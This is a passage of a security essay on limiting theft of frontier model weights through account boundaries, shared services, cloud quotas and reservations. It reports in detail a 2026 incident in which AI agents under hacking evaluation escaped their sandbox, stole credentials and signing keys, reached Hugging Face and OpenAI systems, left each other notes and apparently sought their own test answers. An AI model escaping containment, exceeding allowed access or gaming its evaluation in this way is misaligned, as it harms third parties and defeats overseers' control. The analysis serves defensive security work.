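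In some of these incidents, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some companies they reached $1 million before anyone revoked access. At $100,000 a day, $1 million takes ten days, so some thieves probably had access for days. Their activity was expensive enough to appear on a bill, but copying a checkpoint costs next to nothing by comparison, so a lab that relies on noticing unusual spending would miss it.

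These criminals wanted computing power and model access to sell, and the reports don't describe anyone who set out to steal a frontier model. But a group that sells stolen logins can sell them to a buyer with a different purpose, so the access a login gives matters more than the original thief's motive.

### Researchers whom no split protects

An account boundary around the frontier model is effective at limiting the damage from a stolen login if it belongs to one of the 80 researchers outside the frontier teams. The worst loss is 20% of the lab's value with six accounts and 15% with a full split by model. Splitting by team gives a similar result if the teams hold different models, and splitting by training run adds little protection. All of these figures assume that old access assignments are removed.

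The 40 researchers on the frontier teams need the most valuable model for their work, so a thief who steals one of their logins can reach that model under any split. The same is true if the thief steals the login of an administrator who can grant themselves access to the frontier account.

Anthropic draws a similar line in its security standard, which aims to stop "basic" insiders, meaning employees with no access to systems that process weights. The standard doesn't cover employees who have such access or can request it temporarily. It covers outside criminals who steal a login, but a patient thief who controls a frontier researcher's laptop can do much of what that researcher could do, so Anthropic's controls are probably weakest here. The August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls on weights as the February one, with Anthropic's caveats on six of them redacted. In the August report,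 Anthropic also acknowledges that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

The remaining step is to make the group smaller and its access narrower. Suppose the example lab finds that 28 of the 40 frontier researchers can work through a serving interface, while the other 12 need the files themselves one working day a week, with access granted on request. There is then a 2% chance that a randomly stolen login has an open grant in a given working hour. With only 12 people requesting access, the lab could also have someone check every request.

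The most drastic step is to keep the weights on a network with no connection to the internet. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under such conditions to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments in the near future. A thief with a researcher's ordinary laptop would then have no direct route to the weights on those systems, however many accounts the researcher could sign in to.

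## What a compromised shared service can reach under each split

In the example lab, the same five shared services handle every job on all four models, so they need some access to every account that uses them. The account boundaries that limit a thief with a login stolen from a researcher's laptop may not limit one who takes over a service.

### What each service can open

The table describes a common arrangement. A lab can give each service less access than this.

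| Service | What it does | Credentials it holds | How it leads to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Keeps copies of outside software for jobs to install | Logins for the outside sources, and the role of the machine it runs on | A tampered package runs inside every job that installs it |
| Image registry | Stores the container images that jobs start from | Access to the stored images | A tampered image runs under the job's identity |
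| Job scheduler | Starts jobs on the clusters | Permission to start a job under any job identity | It can start a job that reads any model |
| Build system | Turns code into images and deploys them | Write access to the registry, and deployment roles in serving | It can change the code in any image |
| Secrets store | Gives passwords and keys to jobs and services | A copy of every secret the lab keeps there | It holds whatever keys open the storage |

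The package mirror and the image registry have no permission to read a checkpoint, so they would not appear on a list of identities that can open the storage. But jobs run software from them, and a tampered package can do whatever the job that installs it can do. The example lab starts nearly three smaller jobs an hour, so a tampered version of a common package would be running somewhere within hours. A large training run that installed its packages weeks ago would be safe until it restarted.

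An attacker who compromises one shared service can also use it to reach others. The build system can write to the registry, and the secrets store often holds administrator passwords for the other four. Even the mirror, which looks like the least sensitive of the five, may give an attacker access to everything.

### The minimum that splitting can't lower

If one scheduler starts jobs for the whole lab, a thief who controls it can start a job under every job identity. Exposure is then 1.00, whether the lab splits its accounts by environment (3 accounts), by model (4) or by training run (450).

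If a thief starts with a researcher's login, average exposure is at least the chance that the thief then takes over a service that reaches everything. That chance is 10% in the table.

| Arrangement | Average exposure from the login alone | With a 10% chance of taking over a shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier or other model, by environment | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| By model | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| By training run | 0.35 | 0.42 |
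| Logins that open no weights at all | 0 | 0.10 |

The 10% is the combined chance of compromise for all five services. If the thief has an independent 2% chance of taking over each one, the chance of taking over at least one is 9.6%. Suppose the lab then restricts all the services except the scheduler so that they cannot reach any weights. The minimum drops from about 0.10 to 0.02, which is the scheduler's chance of compromise multiplied by its reach. More accounts would not lower it further. To do that, the lab would have to make the scheduler harder to take over or reduce what it can start.

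### One connector at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems, using software flaws and credentials that other people had left exposed online. The two companies have since published which credentials the agents obtained and what each one gave access to.

The agents began with access to one worker, a program that processes datasets. From there they read the credential of a connector, which is part of the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI reported that the agents used the credential to list about 54 clusters. They gained administrator-level access to more than one cluster less than 13 hours after first running code on the worker.

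Reports differ on how many clusters the agents gained full access to. According to OpenAI's summary, they had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and, in another, a program that could access its host machine's files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the intruder moved into "several internal clusters". According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) by the Italian company noze, the connector alone had administrator access to several clusters. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) goes furthest, reporting that the connector had administrator privileges across the whole environment.

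The connector's full reach was about 2% of the 54 clusters if only one was open, and close to 100% if Intelliway is right. Hugging Face's own account puts it somewhere in between. A company that learns its connector's reach only after a break-in can't have included it in any earlier measure of blast radius.

According to noze, the connector had this much power because a setup error put its account in a Kubernetes group whose members bypass the usual permission checks. That account had administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's many clusters, so the boundaries between those clusters did not stop anyone who held the connector's credential.

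The agents found other credentials with wide reach. The table combines the accounts of OpenAI, noze and Intelliway.

| Credential | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Password in the worker's settings | An internal database, which the agents read but did not change |
| One stored bundle of secrets | 136 production keys |
| Key to the company's private network | 181 devices, and a route to private source code |
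| Key for signing access tokens | New tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted, one of which opened a 731-megabyte private file |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the agents' progress after they could run code to exposed service credentials. A worker that processes datasets does not need 136 keys, so the bundle resembles the wildcard policies described earlier, except that anyone who reads it can use the keys from elsewhere until the company replaces them.

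The agents took little compared with what they could reach. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to contain material for the hacking tests (summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. A thief looking for customers' private models would have had reason to use the same credentials differently, so the five datasets are a poor guide to how much those credentials could reach.

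### One package mirror at OpenAI

Agents in separate runs had left one another notes in OpenAI's package mirror, which stores software. In late June, agents used the credential that many runs shared to gain administrator rights over the mirror.

OpenAI took the mirror offline on July 5, then rebuilt it and stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs. The rebuilt mirror, which many jobs still shared, came online early on July 6. Less than two days later, agents were using it to reach the internet again through a different flaw.

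On July 13, agents stole the key that the mirror used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents from another model, in a separate evaluation, found that key in a part of the mirror that anyone on the network could read without logging in, and used it to make themselves administrators. That day they took control of the Kubernetes cluster the mirror ran on and obtained tokens for three more services: OpenAI's cloud secrets store, its identity system and the build platform for the research environment. They used these tokens to read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring.

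In the example lab's inventory, the package mirror holds nothing that can open a checkpoint. At OpenAI, a compromise that began in a service with the same job reached the secrets store, the identity system and the build platform in one day.

OpenAI's report doesn't say whether the agents read any model weights, or whether any of the 956 secrets would have given them access to weights. It does say that the incident didn't affect customer data. The agents were again looking for test answers, so a finding that they read no weights would be weak evidence that they couldn't have read any.

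On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, agents had read the secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. The five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop would have been long enough to copy out about 25 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection.

The mirror also stored container images, as an image registry does, and agents got it to keep one of their own under the name of a trusted image. Any job that requested the trusted image could then have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

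### Boundaries that held

At Hugging Face, one agent obtained the temporary credentials of a production machine. These let it read information about that machine and the program it was running on, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. At the same company that weekend, the connector's credential gave access to at least one whole cluster because it had broader permissions.

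Machine credentials did not always stop the agents, though. According to noze's summary, agents elsewhere used a machine's identity to get other programs' credentials, which gave them further access.

The boundary was firmer at Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. The agents took full control of a container in which one of Modal's customers ran a public application that required no login. Modal said that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." Modal has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's account matches, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reported that the agents reached another Modal customer.

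A platform like this is a shared service used by strangers, so its owner has to assume that some of them will be careless or hostile. Labs often trust everyone who uses their internal services, but the example lab could run its scheduler as if each of its six teams were an outside customer.

The boundary around the container kept the agents away from Modal's other customers but not from Hugging Face. They ran the campaign from that container, stole the key to Hugging Face's private network, and used it to connect the container to that network. Preventing that connection would have required limits on the container's outbound traffic or a network key that worked only on Hugging Face's own machines. Tailscale, which makes the network software, has suggested replacing stored keys with a system in which a program proves its identity each time it connects.

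Hugging Face also found that its published container images and packages were intact, and it saw no sign of tampering with public models. noze reports that the agents got write access to the source code, but that a review found no unauthorized changes.

### Separate services for each compartment

If a shared service connects all the compartments, the obvious fix is to give each compartment its own copy. The example lab could run a full set of five services for each environment, team, model or training run.

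The next table assumes that each set has a 1% chance per year of a break-in, independently of the others. A compromised set can reach the weights that jobs in its own compartment can read, including the base model for jobs that need it. The row for training runs assumes that 20 of the 90 open runs are on the frontier model.

| One set of services for each | Sets | Sets that reach the frontier model | Reach of the widest set | Yearly chance of losing the frontier model |
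|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lab | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Environment | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3% |
| Team | 6 | 2 | 0.90 | 2% |
| Model | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 1% |
| Training run | 90 | 20 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Frontier or other model | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1% |

Copying the shared services makes it much less likely that one break-in takes everything, but on these assumptions it doesn't make the frontier model safer. With a set of services per environment, a thief can reach that model from three places instead of one, and with a set per run, from 20.

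Assuming that every copy of a service has an equal chance of a break-in overstates the risk of using separate copies, because a service with fewer users is harder to break into. If the chance is proportional to the number of people who can use a service, a set that serves only the 40 frontier researchers has a yearly chance of 0.33% instead of 1%. The real figure is probably between the two, because some flaws can be exploited without a user's login and a smaller set may get less attention from security staff.

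Separate services help more clearly against a thief who starts from a random researcher's login. Giving the frontier group its own set of services, which other researchers can't reach, removes the extra route through the shared ones. The chance of losing the frontier model then falls from 40% to 33% if it has 40 readers, and from 19% to 10% if it has 12, so the lab gains more from separate services once it has cut the number of readers.

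These figures hold only if the copies are separate in practice. OpenAI had at least two instances of its package mirror, and agents left messages on both. A second copy that the same jobs can reach gives a thief another way in. Each copy also needs its own administrators, passwords and signing keys. If one secrets store holds the administrator passwords for all four schedulers, the lab still has one compartment.

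### Whether copies multiply patching

The main objection to copies is that staff must update each one. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a single version of the mirror software list 8 vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. Staff would have to install that version 90 times if each open training run had its own mirror, instead of once for a shared mirror.

Suppose staff miss an urgent update on each copy of the mirror 2% of the time. With 4 copies, the chance that at least one stays vulnerable is about 8%, and with 90 it is about 84%. But a vulnerable copy exposes only its own compartment, and the chance that staff missed the frontier model's copy is still 2%, the same as with a single shared mirror. If a lab has only one frontier copy and updates it first, it is no worse off on this measure. The split by training run creates 20 frontier copies, and the chance that at least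 one of them is out of date is about 33%.

The copies also run the same software, so they share any flaws in it. A shared flaw matters less if a thief in one compartment has no network path to the other copies, but it matters a lot if it is in a part exposed to the internet, because the thief can then attack every copy directly.

Installing updates promptly wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, because the agents kept finding flaws that nobody knew about. Limiting how many jobs can reach a service gives some protection even against unknown flaws, which is the best argument for running separate copies.

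A single service has security advantages. Hugging Face keeps secrets for several clouds, its clusters and its build system in one central store, and a case study credits that store with automated audits, detailed access controls and consistent handling of secrets across all of them. With four stores, staff would have to check four sets of access rules, and an error in a forgotten set could go unfixed for a long time.

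The lab can also leave a service shared and narrow what it can do. This is often cheaper than copying it, and the right restriction depends on the service:

- The clusters can refuse any image that lacks the build system's signature. A thief who controls only the registry then can't get a tampered image to run.
- Each job can receive only the secrets it uses, instead of a bundle.
- The scheduler can start frontier jobs only from a list of approved images.
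- The mirror can require a separate short-lived credential from each job, so that staff can tell which job did what and cut off one without stopping the rest.

The secure version of Kubernetes described earlier goes further, since its scheduler can serve the whole lab without being able to read any model.

OpenAI eventually removed the package mirror from the environment where the agents ran. A lab can do the same where jobs can start from images that already contain their packages. It still needs a scheduler, so the scheduler is the service most worth duplicating for the frontier model.

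### Gateways in front of models

A lab that lets researchers query the frontier model but not open its files needs a service to pass on their requests. Companies that use several models often run a similar service, called an AI gateway, which sends each request to the right model and holds the access keys for all of them.

Attackers have begun to target these gateways. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on internet-exposed AI systems, including the exploitation of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. Attackers harvested credentials, set up persistent access and mined cryptocurrency.

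Whether a gateway raises a lab's exposure depends on the kind of key it holds. If the key only allows queries, a thief who takes over the gateway gets answers from every model, as the contractors with Anthropic's key did, and perhaps researchers' requests. If the same program also loads the weights, or runs under a role that can read the checkpoint store, the thief can get the weight files. The example lab should therefore run its gateway in a different account from the machines that load the models, and the gateway should not be able to read storage or start jobs.

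An extra account clearly helps here. The gateway is among the easiest services to attack because it has to accept requests from all 120 researchers, while the serving machines need to accept requests only from the gateway.

### Changes since the incident

OpenAI's changes cover both shared services and the agents' own sandboxes. It first blocked all outbound traffic from the environment and deleted the private links to a web cache that some research jobs had used to reach the internet. It is now limiting outbound traffic across its research clusters to approved destinations, including traffic routed indirectly through a shared service. High-risk jobs may access only a cached copy of internet content, and only for particular tasks.

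OpenAI is also preventing jobs and services from changing their own network boundaries. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to create internet-facing entry points into OpenAI's cloud environment, which may have exposed some internal systems. An account boundary would not have stopped this, because the credentials had permission to create them.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. noze adds that Hugging Face now blocks programs on the affected cluster from collecting the credentials of the machine they run on. The disclosure doesn't list the change that would matter most for the connector, a separate credential for each cluster, which would limit a thief with one stolen credential to one cluster.

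Stopping a compromised job quickly limits how much it can copy. OpenAI's responders found the agents' activity in the mirror after an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its model monitoring is false. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task.

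A thief who already holds a service's signing key can make new administrator tokens until the lab replaces the key. The thief can do this from any machine that can reach the service, so halting jobs doesn't help.

### The cost of recovery

On the night of July 19 and the next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package mirror. They reinstalled the affected machines and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, a database and the storage behind them. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model most involved and of models derived from it.

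Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its systems, a figure that Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists replacing credentials in bulk and replacing infrastructure instead of repairing it among the measures that worked.

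Separate services reduce the work of replacing secrets after a compromise, even where they don't make the frontier model safer. Suppose the example lab's secrets store held 956 secrets and each took 15 minutes to replace. One person would need 239 hours, or about six working weeks. If the lab split the secrets equally among four stores and a thief took over one, the work would be about 60 hours. But the lab wouldn't know at first which stores the thief had reached, so it would probably replace the secrets in all four unless it could use its logs to rule some out.

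OpenAI also moved the checkpoints of the affected model family to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. These steps were probably meant mainly to keep anyone from running the models. They would also protect the remaining copies from theft, but would have no effect on a copy already stolen.

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all the jobs it knew of that used this model family. Six days later it found one more checkpoint, which had been getting little traffic. A lab with one account per model could have searched a single account for it, if its researchers had followed that split.

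## Quotas and scarce accelerators as limits on splitting

A lab that gives the frontier model its own accounts also needs accelerator capacity in those accounts. Providers set quota separately for each account, and labs reserve accelerators in large blocks, each owned by one account. A split can therefore leave machines idle in one account while jobs wait in another.

### Quota and capacity

Having quota for a machine doesn't mean the provider has the capacity to supply one. According to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, Azure checks quota and capacity separately, so a job can fail for lack of machines in a subscription with plenty of quota. Azure sets quota for each subscription in each region, with one limit on total processor cores and another for each family of machine types. A new machine has to fit under both the total limit and the limit for its family.

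Suppose the example lab has quota for 100 accelerator machines in one subscription and then spreads it evenly over four. The lab can still run 100 machines in total, but a 40-machine job now exceeds the quota of every subscription.

Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes a partial remedy. A customer with an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large organizations, can group its subscriptions and move unused quota among them without asking Microsoft each time. Azure still checks each new machine against the quota of the subscription it runs in, so a person or a script has to move the quota before the job starts. Quota groups don't provide capacity, and Microsoft rejects requests to raise a group's quota when machines are short.

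To be sure of getting machines, a lab has to reserve them. AWS offers Capacity Blocks, which reserve accelerator machines for a fixed period of up to 182 days. A block can hold up to 64 machines, which AWS places close together on a fast network. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, customers can't cancel, split or move a block after buying it.

Suppose each of four accounts owns a block of 64 machines and uses half of it. The lab has 128 idle machines, but a 40-machine job can't start in any of the four accounts. If one account owned all four blocks, its scheduler could pack the same work into two of them and leave the other two free.

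Opening more accounts doesn't get a lab more Capacity Blocks, because AWS limits the whole organization to 256 machines on any date. The larger machine types typically have eight accelerators each, which makes 2,048 accelerators in total. Training a frontier model takes many more, so a frontier lab probably gets most of its machines through a negotiated contract, whose terms for sharing them may differ from the public ones.

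### How much spare capacity separate pools need

A lab needs some spare machines if jobs are to start promptly when demand rises. When demand comes from many independent jobs, their ups and downs partly cancel out, and the typical swing grows only with the square root of the average load. A lab that wants to cover one typical swing at an average load of L machines needs √L spare machines. If it divides the load equally among k separate pools, each pool needs √(L/k), so the total is

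spare = k · √(L/k) = √k · √L

| Separate pools (k) | Load in each | Spare machines in each | Total spare machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 95 |

If the example lab kept a separate pool for each of the 90 training runs it has open at a time, it would need almost as many spare machines as busy ones.

Unequal pools need fewer spare machines than equal ones. If work on the frontier model uses 80 of the 100 machines, a lab that separates it from everything else needs √80 + √20, or about 13 spare machines. Separate pools for all four models, with loads of 80, 10, 5 and 5, need about 17. The boundary around the frontier model, which does the most to limit theft, adds about three spare machines to the 10 that a single shared pool would need.

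The square-root rule assumes that jobs are independent. If every team submits its work before the same conference deadline, the peaks coincide, and a single pool has to cover them all. If every pool always peaks together, splitting requires no extra capacity.

Job size matters too. If the load of 100 consists of ten-machine jobs, the lab runs ten jobs at a time on average, and the typical swing is about 3.2 jobs, or 32 machines. With four separate pools, the swings would still add up to double that, 63 machines. A pool also has to be at least as big as its largest job, even if the formula gives a smaller number.

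The arithmetic fits the example lab's 2,000 smaller jobs a month better than its 30 large runs, which staff can schedule weeks ahead. A lab can also make smaller jobs wait in a queue, so that separate pools delay jobs instead of requiring more machines.

### Sharing a reservation among accounts

All three providers let the owner of a reservation share it with other accounts, called consumers, which start their own machines in it. If every account can draw on the whole reservation, the lab again has a single pool, and a load of 100 needs 10 spare machines however many accounts there are.

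In February 2026, AWS extended sharing to accelerator blocks (*Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts*). The owner can share a block with particular accounts, a group of accounts or the whole organization. In AWS's example, a data science team reserves machines for two weeks and finishes in four days. Without sharing, the machines could sit idle for the other ten days while a computer vision team waits for capacity.

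Quota is a small obstacle to sharing reserved machines between AWS accounts. Machines in a Capacity Block don't count toward an account's ordinary limits. For ordinary reservations, which customers can hold for any length of time, machines used by the accounts sharing the reservation count toward the owner's limit, according to AWS's *Shared Capacity Reservations*. Since August 2026, AWS has also let customers group reservations of different types and have jobs use unreserved machines when the group is full. Those jobs probably need quota in their own accounts.

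Google Cloud lets up to 100 projects in the same organization consume a shared reservation. The same limit applies to its TPU accelerators, according to Google Cloud's *Share a Cloud TPU reservation*. To create the reservation, the owner project needs enough quota for all of it. A machine must match the reservation's properties exactly to use it, and a template for creating such machines works only in its own project, according to Google Cloud's *Create a shared reservation*. Each consumer project therefore needs its own template, and one wrong setting in that template keeps the project's jobs off the reserved machines.

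By default, any machine that matches a Google Cloud reservation uses it automatically. A small experiment could take capacity meant for the frontier model unless the lab requires jobs to specify which reservation to use.

Azure's version is newer. Microsoft employee Tarannum91 (2025) announced it as a preview in *Public Preview for Sharing Capacity Reservation Groups*, with a limit of 100 consumer subscriptions. In October 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China still labeled it a preview. According to Microsoft's *Share a Capacity Reservation Group (Preview)*, the subscription that reserves the machines and the subscriptions that use them all need quota. If a lab reserved 64 machines in one subscription and wanted four others to each be able to use all of them, it would need quota for 320 machines.

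| | AWS Capacity Blocks | Google Cloud shared reservations | Azure shared reservation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can share | Accounts in one organization | Up to 100 consumer projects in one organization | Up to 100 consumer subscriptions |
| Quota | Doesn't count toward ordinary limits | Owner needs enough for the whole reservation | Owner and consumers each need their own |
| Main exclusions | UltraServer blocks, new accounts | Machines that don't match exactly | Block reservations |

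### Where sharing fails

AWS does not let customers share blocks of UltraServers across accounts. UltraServers are sets of machines joined by an especially fast connection between their accelerators. AWS recommends them for the most demanding AI work, so a frontier lab is likely to want them most. Azure does not let customers share one type of reservation, called Block, across subscriptions.

Suppose half of a load of 100 runs on UltraServers and the other half on machines that the lab can share. If four accounts need UltraServers, the lab needs √50 spare machines for the shared half and √(4 × 50) for the UltraServers, about 21 in total. If only one account needs them, the total is about 14. A lab that uses UltraServers only for its frontier model loses nothing by splitting its other work, as long as everything that needs UltraServers runs in one account. Giving each run its own account would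 leave UltraServers idle in one account while another needed them.

AWS's *Share Capacity Blocks* also excludes new accounts and those with a limited billing history. It gives no minimum age and doesn't specify whether the rule covers accounts that only receive machines. If the rule does cover them, a lab that opened a new account for each run could not give that account any shared machines when the run started.

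Shared blocks are first-come, first-served, and the owner gets no priority. If a small experiment takes the machines first, it can keep them until 30 minutes before the block expires. The owner can stop sharing, which prevents new machines from starting but doesn't stop those already running.

A lab can avoid this with ordinary AWS reservations by lending out idle machines that it can reclaim later. Reclaiming them terminates whatever is running, according to AWS's *Interruptible Capacity Reservations*, so the borrowed machines suit jobs that save checkpoints often. Without such a mechanism, the lab needs a rule about who may start jobs in the block and when, and a scheduler or a person to enforce it.

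A lab that splits by model and environment would have 12 accounts, so Google's and Azure's limits of 100 would not affect it. A lab with one project per run would have about 90 open at once, just under the limit, and would exceed it in a few busy months. If it then had to divide its projects between two equal reservations, it would need about 40% more spare capacity.

A smaller problem is that AWS and Azure assign the names of zones, the groups of data centers within a region, separately for each account. "Zone 1" in one Azure subscription may be a different place from "zone 1" in another, and a job that asks for reserved machines under the wrong zone name fails. Staff can look up the true locations once and build them into their scripts.

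### An account for every job on AWS

Giving each training run or job its own account would minimize what a thief could reach from a single job identity, but AWS limits how quickly a customer can create and close accounts. It also allows an organization only 10 accounts by default, so even the 12-account split by model and environment needs an increase. Customers can get up to 50,000 accounts, depending on their qualifications and needs. In August 2026, AWS announced that they can see their limit and usage in its quota console instead of having to ask.

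The limits on how many accounts can be created or closed at the same time don't look serious. Five accounts can be created at once, so at 2,000 jobs a month, with one account per job, creation keeps up as long as each account takes less than about 1.8 hours. Only three can be closed at once, so each closure has to take less than about 1.1 hours.

The problem is that, in any 30-day period, AWS lets a customer close only 250 accounts or 20% of its accounts, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1,000.

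| Accounts in the organization | Closures allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,250 | 250 |
| 1,250 to 5,000 | 20% of the accounts |
| More than 5,000 | 1,000 |

The example lab's 30 large runs a month fit easily within the account limit. AWS says a closed account still counts toward that limit for 90 days, so the lab would have about 90 closed accounts counted in addition to its open ones. If it kept each account for a year after the run, the total would be about 540.

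The 2,000 smaller jobs don't fit within AWS's account limits. Even if the lab closed as many accounts as AWS allows, its open accounts would increase by at least 1,000 a month and exceed 10,000 in the tenth month. Several AWS security services, including Security Hub and Macie, support at most 10,000 accounts, and AWS doesn't raise that limit. The lab would reach 50,000 accounts, counting recently closed ones, in a little under four years.

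A lab could remove accounts from its organization before closing them, which takes them off the count at once. AWS requires a newly created account to be at least four days old before removal, so an account created for a one-hour job would have to stay in the organization for four days. Removed accounts are no longer subject to the organization's policies, including any ban on sharing storage with outsiders, so the lab would have to empty them before removal.

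The practical alternative is to reuse accounts. Innovation Sandbox on AWS (AWS, 2025) lends existing accounts to users for a limited time, and it neither creates nor closes accounts. When a loan ends, an automated job deletes what the user created, checks that the account is clean and returns it to the pool. According to AWS's *Account lifecycle*, if the deletion fails, the account goes into quarantine until an administrator repairs it.

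Suppose an average small job lasts 12 hours and cleaning takes another two. At 2,000 jobs a month, about 39 accounts would be in use at a time, and a manageable pool of 50 would cover most swings in demand. If cleaning failed 1% of the time, staff would have to repair 20 accounts a month.

Reusing accounts weakens the isolation that separate accounts were meant to provide. According to AWS's *Account Cleaner components*, the cleaning software deletes the types of resource it supports, so other types could survive. If a thief in one job left behind a role that trusts an outside account, and the cleaning missed it, the thief could use the role to read the weights of the next job in the reused account.

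The cleaner is also a service shared by every pooled account. It runs from a publicly hosted image and assumes a role in each account that must be able to delete nearly everything there. A thief who tampered with the image could do whatever that role allows in each account it cleaned. A lab that uses this design for jobs that handle weights should host its own copy of the image, block the role from reading storage as far as the cleaning allows, and keep the frontier model's accounts out of the common pool.

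### Limits on policies

A lab with many accounts relies on policies set above them, and AWS raised several of the limits on these in 2026.

| Limit | Before | After | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service control policies on one account, group of accounts or organization root | 5 | 10 | May |
| Length of a service control policy | 5,120 characters | 10,240 characters | May |
| Accounts connected to the single sign-on service, by default | 3,000 | 7,000 | June |
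| Resource control policies in an organization | 1,000 | 2,000 | July |

In May, AWS doubled the maximum number and length of service control policies, which cap permissions across an organization. Because accounts inherit policies from the groups above them, the limits add up. An account at the deepest permitted level, five groups below the root, can now be subject to 70 policies, up from 35. The maximum total text rose fourfold, from 179,200 characters to 716,800. A lab that had struggled to fit all the exceptions to a rule, such as a ban on leaving approved networks, into one policy now has much more room, although longer policies are harder to check.

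The sign-on service previously counted accounts and connected applications toward one quota. In June, AWS gave each its own default quota of 7,000, which customers can raise. Neither the old quota nor the new ones matter to a lab with a few hundred accounts.

Resource control policies are more useful against theft. They limit who can use the storage and other resources in the lab's accounts, whatever the individual storage policies allow, so one policy at the root can stop anyone outside the organization from reading any bucket. The July increase applied only to the number of policies in the whole organization. Each account or group can still have only five attached directly, including one that AWS adds automatically, and each policy is limited to 5,120 characters.

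A lab that wrote a separate resource control policy for each account would have trouble changing them in an emergency. When the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tested the new limit of 2,000 policies, creating them one after another took about 55 minutes (*AWS Organizations' RCP Quota Has Doubled, So I Checked the 2,000 Limit*, 2026). AWS accepts about two policy updates a second, so even a faster script would need about 17 minutes to change all 2,000. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a 1-terabyte model in 13 minutes. An emergency block on reading weights should therefore be a single policy on the root or on the group that holds the frontier accounts, so that one request can change it.

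### Whether a shared reservation connects accounts

A reservation shared by several accounts covers only the right to start machines. None of the three providers gives the reservation's owner or consumers permission to read one another's storage.

| | Owner | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Sees which accounts use the reservation and how many machines each runs, but can't change their machines | See total and free capacity, but not other accounts' machines |
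| Google Cloud | Alone can view and change the reservation | Can start machines in it |
| Azure | Can change the reservation, but by default not consumers' machines | Can list the reservation and start machines in it |

A thief who takes over a consumer account on AWS can see how much of the reservation is free, which might reveal when a large run starts. The thief could also fill the free machines and delay the frontier model's next run. The reservation's owner would see which account was responsible but couldn't stop its machines, so somebody would have to stop them from inside that account. The delay could be expensive, but it wouldn't expose the weights.

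The permissions a lab grants to set up sharing are a bigger risk. On Azure, the reservation's administrator needs a right in each consumer subscription, and someone in each consumer subscription needs rights on the reservation. Microsoft lists the few narrow permissions required, and notes that people who already hold the Owner or Contributor role on both sides need no others. An engineer in a hurry might grant those broad roles instead, and a thief with one stolen login could then change resources in both subscriptions. Microsoft strongly recommends keeping reservations in one main subscription, since having many subscriptions share with each other creates confusion.

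On AWS, the administrator of the management account has to turn on sharing for the whole organization. After that, accounts automatically receive whatever others in the organization share with them. The same service also shares resources other than reservations, so a lab should use a service control policy to limit who can share what. It should also restrict sharing of ordinary reservations, because AWS lets owners share them with accounts outside the organization.

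Google Cloud's *Best practices for shared reservations* recommends that the owner project create reservations and run nothing in them. Google Cloud's reason is cost tracking, but the arrangement also helps security because, if the owner project contains only reservations, a thief who takes it over can disrupt work but finds no weights there.

A shared cluster is much riskier than a shared reservation, because one scheduler starts every team's jobs, and a thief who controls it may gain access to all their models. With a shared reservation, each account starts its own machines and runs jobs under its own identities.

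The shared cluster wastes less time between jobs, because moving a machine from one account to another means shutting it down and starting a new one. If that takes ten minutes, a one-hour job loses about 14% of its machine time, while a 90-day run loses almost nothing. The example lab could therefore put the smaller jobs of its three less valuable models on one shared cluster and give the frontier model its own machines from a shared reservation, with its own scheduler. Small jobs that read frontier weights would still have to run on the frontier machines, despite the lost time.

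## Cost, operational toil and researcher friction

If a lab shares one accelerator reservation among its accounts, splitting no longer leaves machines idle. But each account still adds provider charges, maintenance work for staff and interruptions for researchers. In the example lab, the interruptions cost far more than the charges or the upkeep. They also matter most for security, because people who find the rules slow look for ways around them.

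### What an account adds to the bill

An empty AWS account costs almost nothing. ProGlove, which makes wearable barcode scanners, gives each customer a separate account. According to InfoQ's *AWS Details How One Customer Scaled to One Million Lambda Functions* (2026), an idle account costs ProGlove less than a dollar a month because its software shuts down when not in use.

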